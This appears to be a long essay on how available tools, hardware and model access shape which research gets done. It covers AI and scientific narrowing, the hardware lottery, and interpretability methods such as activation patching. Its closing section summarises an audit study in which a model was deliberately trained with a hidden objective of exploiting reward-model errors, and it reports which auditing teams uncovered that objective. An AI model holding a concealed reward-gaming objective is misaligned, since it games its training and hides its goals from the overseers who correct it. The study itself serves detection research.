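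Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers were less evenly distributed across subjects. This second measure is useful because the furthest paper in a sample can be an outlier. Together, I think the two measures are good evidence that AI papers are more concentrated, but the evidence that AI caused a field to narrow is weak.

The other main finding is that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other at a 22% lower rate when that work involves AI. For example, ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs. If the papers in nine of those pairs cite each other, the rate is 20%, and a rate 22% lower would leave about seven pairs. Hao and colleagues see the lower rate as a sign that researchers crowd around popular topics and take little notice of each other. But a botanist and a radiologist may both cite an AI method without having a reason to cite one another, so a low rate can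 also mean that a method has spread to unrelated subjects.

A raw comparison can greatly exaggerate how much AI helps a scientist's career. In the study by Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. The study then compared scientists who took up AI in their third year with others whose early records were similar. By the tenth year, the AI users had only 9.61% more papers and 24.45% more citations a year. These early adopters may differ from AI users in general, but most of the original gap probably comes from differences in who adopts AI rather than from its effects. The study has no equally close comparison for the narrowing, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causation.

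A more recent study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), reports that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and gets more citations. The result depends on how scientists use AI, and research that adapted it to a field's own questions, instead of simply importing it, did well on both novelty and citations. This finding is a correlation, like Hao and colleagues' comparison. The two don't contradict each other, because many papers can each be new in some respect and still cover similar topics.

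### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Furman and Teodoridis measured the range of each researcher's work, while the main result on AI concerns whole collections of papers. Each researcher's range can grow while the field's shrinks. Suppose ten researchers each work on two problems that nobody else studies, so their field covers 20. A new tool lets each of them work on three, but they all take up the same two popular problems and keep only one of their own. Each researcher's range has grown by half, while the field's has fallen from 20 problems to 12.

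The mouse study measured the variety of research that followed from a single mouse. Hao and colleagues have a similar measure, the distance between a paper and the most distant paper that cites it. By this measure, the research that followed AI papers was 3.46% *wider* than the research that followed other papers. The two studies therefore agree where their measures are most similar. Neither the mouse study nor the Kinect study measured the breadth of a whole field, so we don't know whether mouse genetics or computer science became more varied overall or whether the gains drew research away from other topics.

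Who gains access probably matters too. The NIH agreements brought in institutions that had never cited the mice, and their researchers are likely to bring new questions. But AI has also attracted many newcomers. In physics, the share of researchers using it grew about 362-fold between 1980 and 2025. Newcomers can't explain the difference unless those who took up AI were moving toward the same subjects.

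Most AI tools learn from large collections of existing data, so they are most useful on topics where others have already collected plenty. A laboratory with an engineered mouse or a Kinect, by contrast, can make its own observations on a subject that nobody has studied. AI tools may therefore draw scientists towards data-rich topics, a streetlight effect like the one in gene research, where existing reagents and knowledge favour familiar genes. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics with more data. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 in the years up to 2022 and 0.43 since then. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or its funding priority.

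I find this explanation plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlations suggest. Hao and colleagues estimated how much data a topic had from how often its papers used words such as "data" and "dataset", and papers that use AI are likely to use those words anyway. They also divided topics into ten levels of data abundance and found that AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers at every level. A shortage of data in some topics may steer AI users away from them, but it can't explain all of the concentration.

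If data are part of the reason AI narrows research, AI that helps scientists collect new observations should narrow it less than AI that analyses existing ones. Hao and colleagues want developers to build more AI that helps with collection. AI agents that run alignment experiments can already produce some of their own data, though this is easier for them because the experiments take place on computers.

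### AlphaFold and the less-studied proteins

AlphaFold would be a good test of these explanations, because it gave biologists a free prediction for nearly every human protein, including those that few people had studied. If missing structures kept biologists away from these neglected proteins, more biologists should have begun studying them. But AlphaFold also learned from existing data and works best when it can compare a protein with many relatives. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) lists orphan proteins, which have few or no known relatives, among those whose predictions still need improvement. AlphaFold may therefore have been least helpful for some of the proteins that biologists knew little about.

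*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examines whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more with computer scientists. It compares each year with 2019, before AlphaFold's release. The estimated effect was not statistically significant in 2020, and it declined between 2022 and 2024. The study attributes the decline to simpler software, better tutorials and a version that runs in a web browser, which made a computer scientist less necessary. Fading early enthusiasm might also explain it. If the study's explanation is right, AlphaFold became available to many biologists only when they could use it without help, some time after its release, whereas the Kinect needed little specialist skill almost from the start. A study of only the first year or two could then miss most of AlphaFold's effect on which proteins biologists choose.

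Researchers could measure that effect by comparing two groups of human proteins that had equally few papers in 2020: those whose structures biologists had already worked out by experiment, and those without a known structure. AlphaFold added much more information about the second group, so if the lack of structures was holding back research, papers on that group should have grown faster after the predictions became freely available in 2021. The comparison would be imperfect because proteins without a known structure are often difficult to handle in the laboratory, and a prediction doesn't make them easier to purify. Researchers would also have to count papers on well-studied proteins to find out whether biologists had moved away from them or had used AlphaFold to publish more about everything.

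## Neural networks and graphics processors: the hardware lottery

Computer scientists got a cheap motion sensor because Microsoft wanted to sell a games accessory. The chips that now train most neural networks, graphics processing units (GPUs), also came from the entertainment market, where manufacturers first sold them to improve the pictures in games and films. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s some researchers began using them to train neural networks, which few of their colleagues considered promising. Within about ten years, neural networks were the main approach to recognising images.

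In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this kind of luck has often decided which ideas succeed in computer science. An idea wins the lottery in her sense if it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and not because it is "superior to alternative research directions". Historians can often find evidence that an idea suited the available tools, but it is much harder to show that competing ideas were as good, because that depends on how they would have done with tools that suited them.

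### Ideas that waited for a machine

Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. He died in 1871, and engineers did not rediscover ideas such as the stored program until the Second World War, when they could test them with vacuum tubes already in use for radio and radar. The example shows that missing tools can delay a good idea, but not that they can make it lose to a worse one, which Hooker also wants to show.

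Neural networks are a better example because they had rivals. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by the end of the 1980s. By Hooker's count, they invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a network, in 1963 and then reinvented it twice. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues combined it with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Yet most of the field did not accept deep networks (those with many layers) as promising until decades later.

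Hooker attributes the delay largely to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU can carry out almost any instruction, but it does few at once and has to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Designing a different chip made little commercial sense, because ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010 and could soon overtake a specialised one. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Engineers made some chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the chips had too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns. AI researchers therefore came to treat hardware as something they had to work around.

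GPUs escaped this problem because gamers paid for them. Since the chips weren't developed for neural networks, they are also useful evidence that available tools shape research. But other things changed in the same years. According to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, the older ideas needed large datasets as well as powerful computers, and researchers were also improving their training methods.

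One of the papers Hooker cites comes closer to separating these causes. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues set a record on a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used since the 1990s. They used backpropagation, a decades-old learning method, and the images they added were distorted copies of the originals. Most of the improvement probably came from using graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network.

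### Three machines instead of a thousand

Google trained some of the largest neural networks of the time on CPUs, so Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on them. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, a program that spread a network with billions of weights over tens of thousands of CPU cores. In one experiment, Google used 16,000 cores in 1,000 machines to train a network on unlabelled images from YouTube, and some of its artificial neurons came to respond to faces and cats. Training such networks on CPUs was too expensive for almost everyone else.

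A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three machines with GPUs (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Hooker gives their equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which seems to describe one machine, with its processors counted as cores. Each machine had two four-core processors and four GPUs, so the three together had 24 cores and 12 GPUs. The saving was still large, as The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's machines at around $1 million and the GPU system at around $20,000. The lower figure probably covers only the three machines, because the 64 graphics cards in the group's full 16-machine cluster would have cost more than that by themselves.

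Coates and colleagues trained a network with about 1.8 billion weights on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Its best neuron for faces distinguished them from other images with 88.2% accuracy, and its best neuron for cats reached 73.0%, compared with 64.7% for guessing. They then used the full cluster to train a network with 11.2 billion weights. Its best neurons did slightly worse, at 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats. They concluded that they had not yet found algorithms and a network design that made good use of the extra size. GPUs let many more groups train large networks, but those groups still needed better ideas to benefit from them.

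### Languages and libraries

Hooker thinks software had a similar influence. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules for the computer to apply. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people who studied them used lower-level languages such as C++, which took more work. MATLAB made neural networks easier to program in the early 1990s, and the libraries Lush and Torch followed in 2002. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it suited the languages researchers knew.

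That is plausible, but the influence also ran the other way, since John McCarthy created LISP in the late 1950s for symbolic AI. The same problem arises with popular genes, because laboratories make materials for the genes they already study. LISP could still have kept the next generation in symbolic AI, because students who had spent years mastering it had good reason to choose problems it could handle.

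Existing software still makes some ideas easier to test than others. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026) says that GPUs are usually the first choice for neural networks partly because they have mature, standardised libraries. A student with a GPU, a free library and somebody else's published code has something close to the standardized package that spread oncogene research. But to test an unusual idea, the student may first have to write a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a particular kind of chip. This takes skill, and Coates and colleagues' first attempt at an important kernel ran at 300 billion operations a second on GPUs that could do more than 1,000 billion.

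### Why a chip favours some calculations

A chip can reach its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough to keep it busy. The roofline model, a standard way to estimate performance, therefore takes the smaller of two limits:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can supply each second. The other important quantity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves, depends on the calculation.

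Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), each 4,096 by 4,096. The answer contains about 16.8 million numbers, and each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 137 billion operations. If every number takes 2 bytes, and the chip reads both matrices once and writes the answer once, it moves about 101 million bytes. Adding the same two matrices moves as many bytes but takes only one operation for each number in the answer.

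The table compares a chip that resembles a recent data-centre GPU with an invented CPU. The GPU-like chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and a bandwidth of 3 trillion bytes a second. The CPU has a peak of 2 trillion operations a second and a bandwidth of 0.3 trillion bytes a second.

| | Multiplying the matrices | Adding the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 16.8 million |
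| Bytes moved | 101 million | 101 million |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | 0.17 |
| Attainable speed on the GPU, per second | 1,000 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Attainable speed on the CPU, per second | 2 trillion | 0.05 trillion |
| Gain from moving to the GPU | 500 times | 10 times |

To reach this GPU's peak speed, a calculation needs about 333 operations for each byte of data it moves to or from memory. Matrix multiplication reaches the peak because memory could supply enough data for about four times that speed. Addition reaches about 0.05% of the peak, and a faster arithmetic unit wouldn't help because the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

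Matrix multiplication and addition both run faster on the GPU than on the CPU, but the speedup for multiplication is 50 times larger. If two research ideas took equally long on the CPU, and one relied on matrix multiplication while the other relied on operations like addition, the first would run 50 times faster than the second on the GPU, even though neither idea had become better or worse.

Even a small amount of work that doesn't suit a GPU can greatly reduce the speedup. Suppose a network spends 90% of its time on the CPU multiplying matrices and 10% on an operation that behaves like addition. On the GPU, the network runs about 85 times faster instead of 500, and that operation now takes about 85% of the time. A researcher who wants to try many versions of the network has a strong reason to drop the operation, even if it was the interesting part of the idea.

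Researchers can sometimes change an idea to suit the chip. In Google's design, each neuron looked at its own small patch of the image, so most of the possible connections were missing and fast code for complete matrices didn't work. Coates and colleagues grouped neurons into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the calculation into many smaller matrix multiplications. Their three main kernels then ran at 702 to 885 billion operations a second. The network still learned to detect faces and cats much as Google's had, so the change seems to have done little harm, though other ideas may not work as well after such a change.

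### Capsule networks

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes the best-known recent case, in which Barham and Isard ran into trouble while working on capsule networks. In an ordinary network, each neuron outputs a single number. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton's 2017 design replaced neurons with capsules, which output several numbers and can describe a part of an object in more detail. Capsules for parts predict how a larger object is arranged, and when their predictions agree, they pass their output to that object's capsule. The design was meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects.

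Barham and Isard found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. Suppliers put most of their effort into tuning a few kernels that nearly everyone uses, and capsules needed different ones. Some programs can generate new kernels automatically, but even for a conventional convolution, an hour's search could produce code that was eight times too slow. Another search beat hand-written code after about 17 minutes, which is a good result for one kernel, but a whole network can need many.

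The best practical option was to assemble capsules from operations that the libraries already supported. This meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation required. Moving 100 times more data would reduce a calculation from 1,000 operations per byte to 10. In the roofline model, the calculation could then use only 3% of the peak speed of the GPU in the table.

Barham and Isard argue that the problem extends to programming languages. They would like programmers to refer to the dimensions of their data by names such as "height" or "colour" instead of by position, but the standard kernels accept data in only a few fixed layouts. Few people want to build support for a feature that no language uses, and language designers have little reason to add a feature that runs slowly without that support.

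All this shows that unusual ideas are hard to investigate, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on a different chip. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, note that nobody had made the original design work on reasonably large datasets despite major efforts. They argue that its capsules never form the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was the idea's main point. If they are right, a faster chip would only have trained the same flawed network sooner. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, dispute another supposed advantage of capsule networks, their greater robustness.

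In *CapsAcc*, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique proposed a chip design for capsule networks because existing accelerators (chips that speed up particular kinds of calculation) would not run them efficiently. But they designed it for inference (running a network after training), so it would not have helped people who needed to train new versions.

A defender of capsules could reply that convolutional networks also went through many versions before they worked well, and that slow experiments gave capsules fewer chances to improve. This is a fair defense of the general idea, since Mitterreiter and colleagues examined a particular implementation. Hooker leaves open whether capsules are the future of computer vision and uses them only to show what researchers lose when they depart from standard components.

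### Moving software between chips

Hooker later helped measure part of this problem. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well three popular software libraries for neural networks worked on a GPU and a TPU. They tested 63 to 65 functions from each library, including the 20 most used and random samples from every level of popularity. They used the library's own tests where possible, and counted a function as failing if it failed any test.

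| Library | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Popular functions were not much more reliable, with 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failing on the TPU. Among the PyTorch functions that worked, 81.4% were more than ten times slower there than on a GPU, and the running time of one sorting function rose from 0.157 to 948 milliseconds. Using a newer GPU barely changed the failure rates.

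JAX ran nearly everything on the same TPU where PyTorch struggled, so most of PyTorch's trouble came from its software, not the chip. Google's engineers developed JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch got TPU support later through a separate library. This suggests that some apparent hardware lotteries are really software lotteries, which people can correct without spending tens of millions of dollars on a chip. The correction still takes work, and a group that switches from PyTorch to JAX has to rewrite its own code and do without much of other people's code.

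The figures probably overstate the practical difficulty. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, and say that long training runs may behave differently. On the TPU, about a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures came from its less precise number format, which neural networks often tolerate. The libraries have also changed since 2023. A larger limitation is that GPUs and TPUs are both suited to matrix multiplication, so the difficulty of moving code between them is weak evidence about ideas that need a completely different machine. Mince and colleagues also did not look for projects that researchers had abandoned because of these difficulties.

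### Newer ideas on newer chips

Tsetlin machines, which learn rules made of simple logical conditions instead of adjusting weights, fit GPUs badly. According to *FastOmniTMAE* (2026), they rely on operations such as AND, OR and NOT, while GPUs devote most of their circuitry to multiplying and adding fractional numbers. The paper's method ran efficiently on CPUs, but even on a high-end Nvidia H100 system its performance was limited compared with deep learning, because much of the hardware was idle. The chip's fastest circuits can't perform the logical operations at all, which is a different problem from a shortage of bandwidth.

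Chips can also become less suited to a field that already uses them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and it needs exact arithmetic on large numbers. *FHECore* (2026) reports that GPU makers increasingly favour the short, imprecise number formats that suit AI. It still describes GPUs as the most realistic chips for this kind of encryption, partly because of their advanced memory systems, and proposes adding support for it.

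The Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, fits current chips well because it processes all the words of a training text together through large matrix multiplications. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPUs made the Transformer the easiest choice and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. He points out that different regions of the brain have different structures, while AI developers use the same design for text, images and sound. This is a reason to try other designs, but weak evidence that they would work better, because engineers need not solve a problem the way evolution did.

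Chipmakers are experimenting too, although mostly to run existing kinds of network more efficiently. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from flexible CPUs and GPUs to more efficient chips that do fewer things. Some designs put the arithmetic inside or next to the memory, which should help with calculations that perform few operations per byte. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) also covers neuromorphic chips, which are partly modeled on the nervous system. An idea that does badly on a GPU might do better on one of these chips, if its supporters can get the chip and the software to use it.

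### Whether the winners deserved to win

The most obvious objection to the hardware lottery argument is that companies build hardware for ideas that already work. Google designed TPUs after neural networks had proved useful, so the chips are partly a result of that success. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in Computer Architecture Today, describe a loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build more specialised chips for them. Even if an algorithm first succeeded on its merits, this loop could disadvantage a better idea that came later.

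Chipmakers respond to new research, at least when it helps the dominant approach. In 2020 Hooker listed two ways of shrinking neural networks that chips supported poorly, one of which stores weights with less precision, and predicted that chipmakers would soon support them. The short number formats that *FHECore* describes suggest she was at least partly right. These formats make ordinary neural networks more efficient, but they don't help rival approaches that have no customers.

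Another objection is that neural networks succeeded on merit. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg connect this objection with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the methods which gain most from additional compute eventually win. Hooker was sceptical in 2020 that making networks larger would remain worthwhile. One of her examples was an image classifier that nearly doubled in size, from 21.8 to 41.1 million weights, while its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Developers have since trained far larger networks that can do far more, so her scepticism looks weaker now. Their success shows that neural networks were a very good idea, but not whether they were the best one, because no rival has received anything like the same investment.

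Running well on cheap hardware is also a merit. A method that costs $1,000 to run is better for most purposes than a slightly more accurate one that costs $100,000. In defining the hardware lottery, Hooker distinguishes an idea's fit with the hardware from its superiority, but the two are hard to separate for someone with a fixed budget. The distinction makes more sense for a whole field over a longer period, because a field can change its hardware.

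Suppose a $50 million chip would cut the cost of each experiment with a new method from $100,000 to $1,000. The chip would pay for itself after about 505 experiments. A company can count on many more than that for an established method, but nobody can promise that many for a new one, because researchers would have to run quite a few experiments to find out whether the method was worth pursuing. Hooker adds that a chip is economically viable only if people use it for more than three years. An investor may therefore sensibly refuse to fund a chip that would have been worth building, just as each laboratory in the earlier example left the shared tool to somebody else.

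The hardest objection to answer is that researchers have rarely tested the losing ideas on hardware suited to those ideas. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Without such tests, anyone whose method failed can blame the chips, and Hooker's critics can't use a method's failure on GPUs to show that it was bad.

Small experiments, which even a slow chip can run, are a fair test of many ideas, but they might have missed the promise of deep neural networks. Hooker says these networks improved dramatically once GPUs let researchers add layers. When an idea works only at a large scale, researchers need a large machine before they have any results to justify one.

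### What would demonstrate a lottery

To demonstrate a hardware lottery, researchers would have to compare two ideas in a way that doesn't depend on the chip's speed. They could give both the same data, number of operations and tuning effort, and repeat the comparison at several sizes to see which improves faster. If the less popular idea did at least as well, and there were records of people dropping it because it ran too slowly, the hardware would be the most likely reason it lost. Engineers could then estimate its speed on a suitable chip by counting its operations and the bytes it moves. They could also try it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture, although Hooker warns that programming one is slow and painful.

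Neural networks come closest to meeting this standard. They did poorly while CPUs were the only practical choice, then overtook their rivals after the hardware improved for unrelated reasons. In at least one case, they did so with an old algorithm and old data. If anyone won a lottery here, it was the supporters of the methods that dominated before GPUs. There is no comparable evidence for any idea that is losing today. Tsetlin machines would be sensible to test, because they already run well on CPUs and a chip for simple logic should be fairly easy to design.

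The spread of TPUs offers another way to test whether chips influence which ideas researchers pursue. Google's researchers could use TPUs several years before outsiders could rent them, so one could compare the network designs that Google's groups published before and after they got the chips with those of similar groups that had only GPUs. If Google's groups moved towards designs that suited TPUs, and the others followed only when they got access, that would be good evidence of such an influence. But it would not show whether the ideas they gave up were better than the ones they pursued.

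## Interpretability research and access to model weights

Anyone with enough money can rent a GPU, but researchers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually can't buy access to the weights of the closed models these companies sell. Interpretability researchers must therefore join one of the companies or study a model with released weights. This has strongly influenced which models they study. It is less clear that it has misled them, because what they learn from a released model may also be true of a closed one.

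### What each level of access allows

| Access | Experiments it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Testing how a model answers and how its answers change with the prompt | The probabilities of answers it didn't give |
| Output probabilities | Measuring confidence, or comparing two answers chosen in advance | The computation behind the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adding or weakening a behaviour, then testing the altered model | What the training changed inside the model |
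| Weights | Reading and changing activations, and training the model in any way | Which training texts led to a behaviour |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Tracing when an ability appeared and which texts contributed to it | Little, apart from the cost of repeating the training |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of output probabilities with an example. A camper has forgotten her pillow, so she fills an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher might compare the probabilities of "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. If the model simply answers "clothes", the researcher can't make that comparison from its text. Asking the model to state the two probabilities doesn't help either, because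 the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Some APIs return probabilities for the model's own output, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that gives them for any word a researcher chooses.

Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Michaelov and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison. A closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so a researcher can't tell whether the language model itself produced an answer. Researchers with only text access can still show that a system can do something, because one recorded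 answer is enough to prove it.

Companies don't always grant the levels of access in the table in that order. A company can offer fine-tuning without probabilities, or let researchers read activations without giving them the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue for more access to activations without weights in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They report that outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities often get only text, and that two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

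### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a network produce an answer. Suppose they give a model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the natural next word is "John". The network gives every possible next word a score, so the researchers can subtract John's score from Mary's to see which name it favours. With invented scores, the experiment goes like this:

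1. They run the first sentence and save the activations. Mary's score is 3 higher than John's.
2. They run the second sentence. John's score is now 3 higher, so the difference is −3.
3. They run the second sentence again. When the network reaches one chosen component, they overwrite its output with the value they saved from the first sentence, and let the remaining computation continue.
4. They measure the difference again.

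If the difference has risen from −3 to 0, the copied value has closed half of the original gap:

(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 50%

If it rises only to −2.9, the copied value has closed less than 2% of the gap, and that component probably contributes little on its own. The researchers then repeat steps three and four for the other components.

An outsider with output probabilities for both names could measure the difference between the two original runs. But the third step takes place inside the network, so somebody has to run the weights with the experimenter's code inserted. Changing the prompt can't replace patching, because a different name alters many activations at once, while patching alters one and shows its effect.

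In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions of this kind to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. They attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and sorted those 26 into seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The circuit also contains backup heads, which do more of the copying when researchers disable the heads that usually do it, so the model can still produce the same answer without a component that normally matters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, similarly warns that patching doesn't guarantee a complete causal picture.

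The same experiment is much harder on a large model. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of sentences. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 16,000 heads, and each run takes over 3,000 times as much computation, so testing them all would take more than 300,000 times as much. Researchers can estimate the effects of many patches at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each activation, but someone who can run the weights still has to compute those gradients.

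### Models and tools that made the work doable

GPT-2 small was a practical choice because OpenAI had released its weights in 2019, it ran on an ordinary laptop, and it wrote English well enough to pick the right name. The task was convenient too, because each sentence has one correct answer and a program can produce thousands more by changing the names. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that researchers could explain a natural behaviour of a language model in detail, and didn't claim that the sentences were important in themselves. They took their success as evidence that the same might be possible for larger models.

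Software soon made such studies easier. Researchers had often written their own code to read and change values as a network ran. TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, loads open models in a rewritten form that lets users do this at each intermediate step. A newcomer could take the library, GPT-2 small and a published method, and start patching within a day, which made the combination something like Fujimura's standardized package. The library supported only certain models, so studying any other took more work.

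The non-profit group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training, which they can't do with finished weights alone. The group trained models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights on the same texts in the same order, and published checkpoints from throughout the training. Pythia is a fairly unusual case of people building a tool to study a question they already had. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of the models that people could build. Later releases have helped a little, including copies of Pythia trained from different random starting points and the OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 models, which come with their training data.

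Other groups have released tools for interpreting a model along with its weights or soon after. The best known are sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable idea, such as a place or a tone of voice. Training sparse autoencoders for every layer is expensive, so Google DeepMind saved other researchers a great deal of work in 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a free collection for its Gemma 2 models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma Scope as an example of how openness can help safety research.

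Llama Scope did the same for a Llama model, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the two Gemma collections are the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion weights. A group that wants to study features in a model of that size therefore has a good reason to choose Gemma, even if another model would suit its question better.

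Large models remained hard to study even after companies released them. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in data centres can hold. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a service that lets researchers share one running copy of a model. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with the NNsight library, which sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF runs the experiment inside a model that is already loaded and returns only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, a few lines of code raise the activity of three neurons in a smaller Llama model, which then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

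No single laboratory had much reason to build a shared tool like NDIF for itself, but the US National Science Foundation funded it with a grant that NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* puts at $9 million. Northeastern University runs NDIF, which says access is free and lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models. Europe has a similar service called eDIF.

### Which models the papers study

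Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers published since 2019 that examined the internals of open-weight models. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models came out during that period. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times larger than the typical model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times larger.

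So releasing the weights was not enough to get most researchers to use the larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and equipment held them back, which is plausible given the memory these models need. But they were introducing a service that removes those obstacles, and their count can't show how many researchers would have preferred a larger model. Some researchers probably chose a small one because they could examine it thoroughly. Others must have started before the better models were available, since a paper from the spring of 2023 reports work from 2022. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also drew their sample from the references of one survey and had to estimate the scores of some models, mostly older ones, from their size.

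*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on whether language models have learned grammar. Of the results, 30% came from a single model, Google's BERT from 2018, and 58% came from BERT and its variants. Graichen and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT's early availability, but also to its good performance and suitability for many questions. The articles also covered grammar unevenly. Most dealt with topics such as parts of speech and agreement, which existing language software handles fairly easily, especially in English. Far fewer dealt with questions that also involve meaning, such as what a pronoun refers to.

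That looks like a streetlight effect, though criticism may also change a field's methods. Probing, which trains a small classifier to find out what information a model's activations contain, can detect information that the model never uses. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in the review fell from 27 in 2022, when an influential critique appeared, to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues connect the fall with the critique, but interest was also moving from BERT to models that write text, so the critique may not be the only cause.

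*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It includes many findings from experiments that intervene in open-weight models, but almost none from such experiments on closed models, because researchers can't access their weights. Most of the catalogued findings also rest on a single model, so a reader can't tell whether they apply to language models in general or only to the one that was convenient to study.

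### An audit with and without the weights

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could discover an objective deliberately trained into a model. Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers first trained a language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

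Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth had only API access and no training data, and didn't find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the experiment among the studies that treat detecting deception as a question of access.

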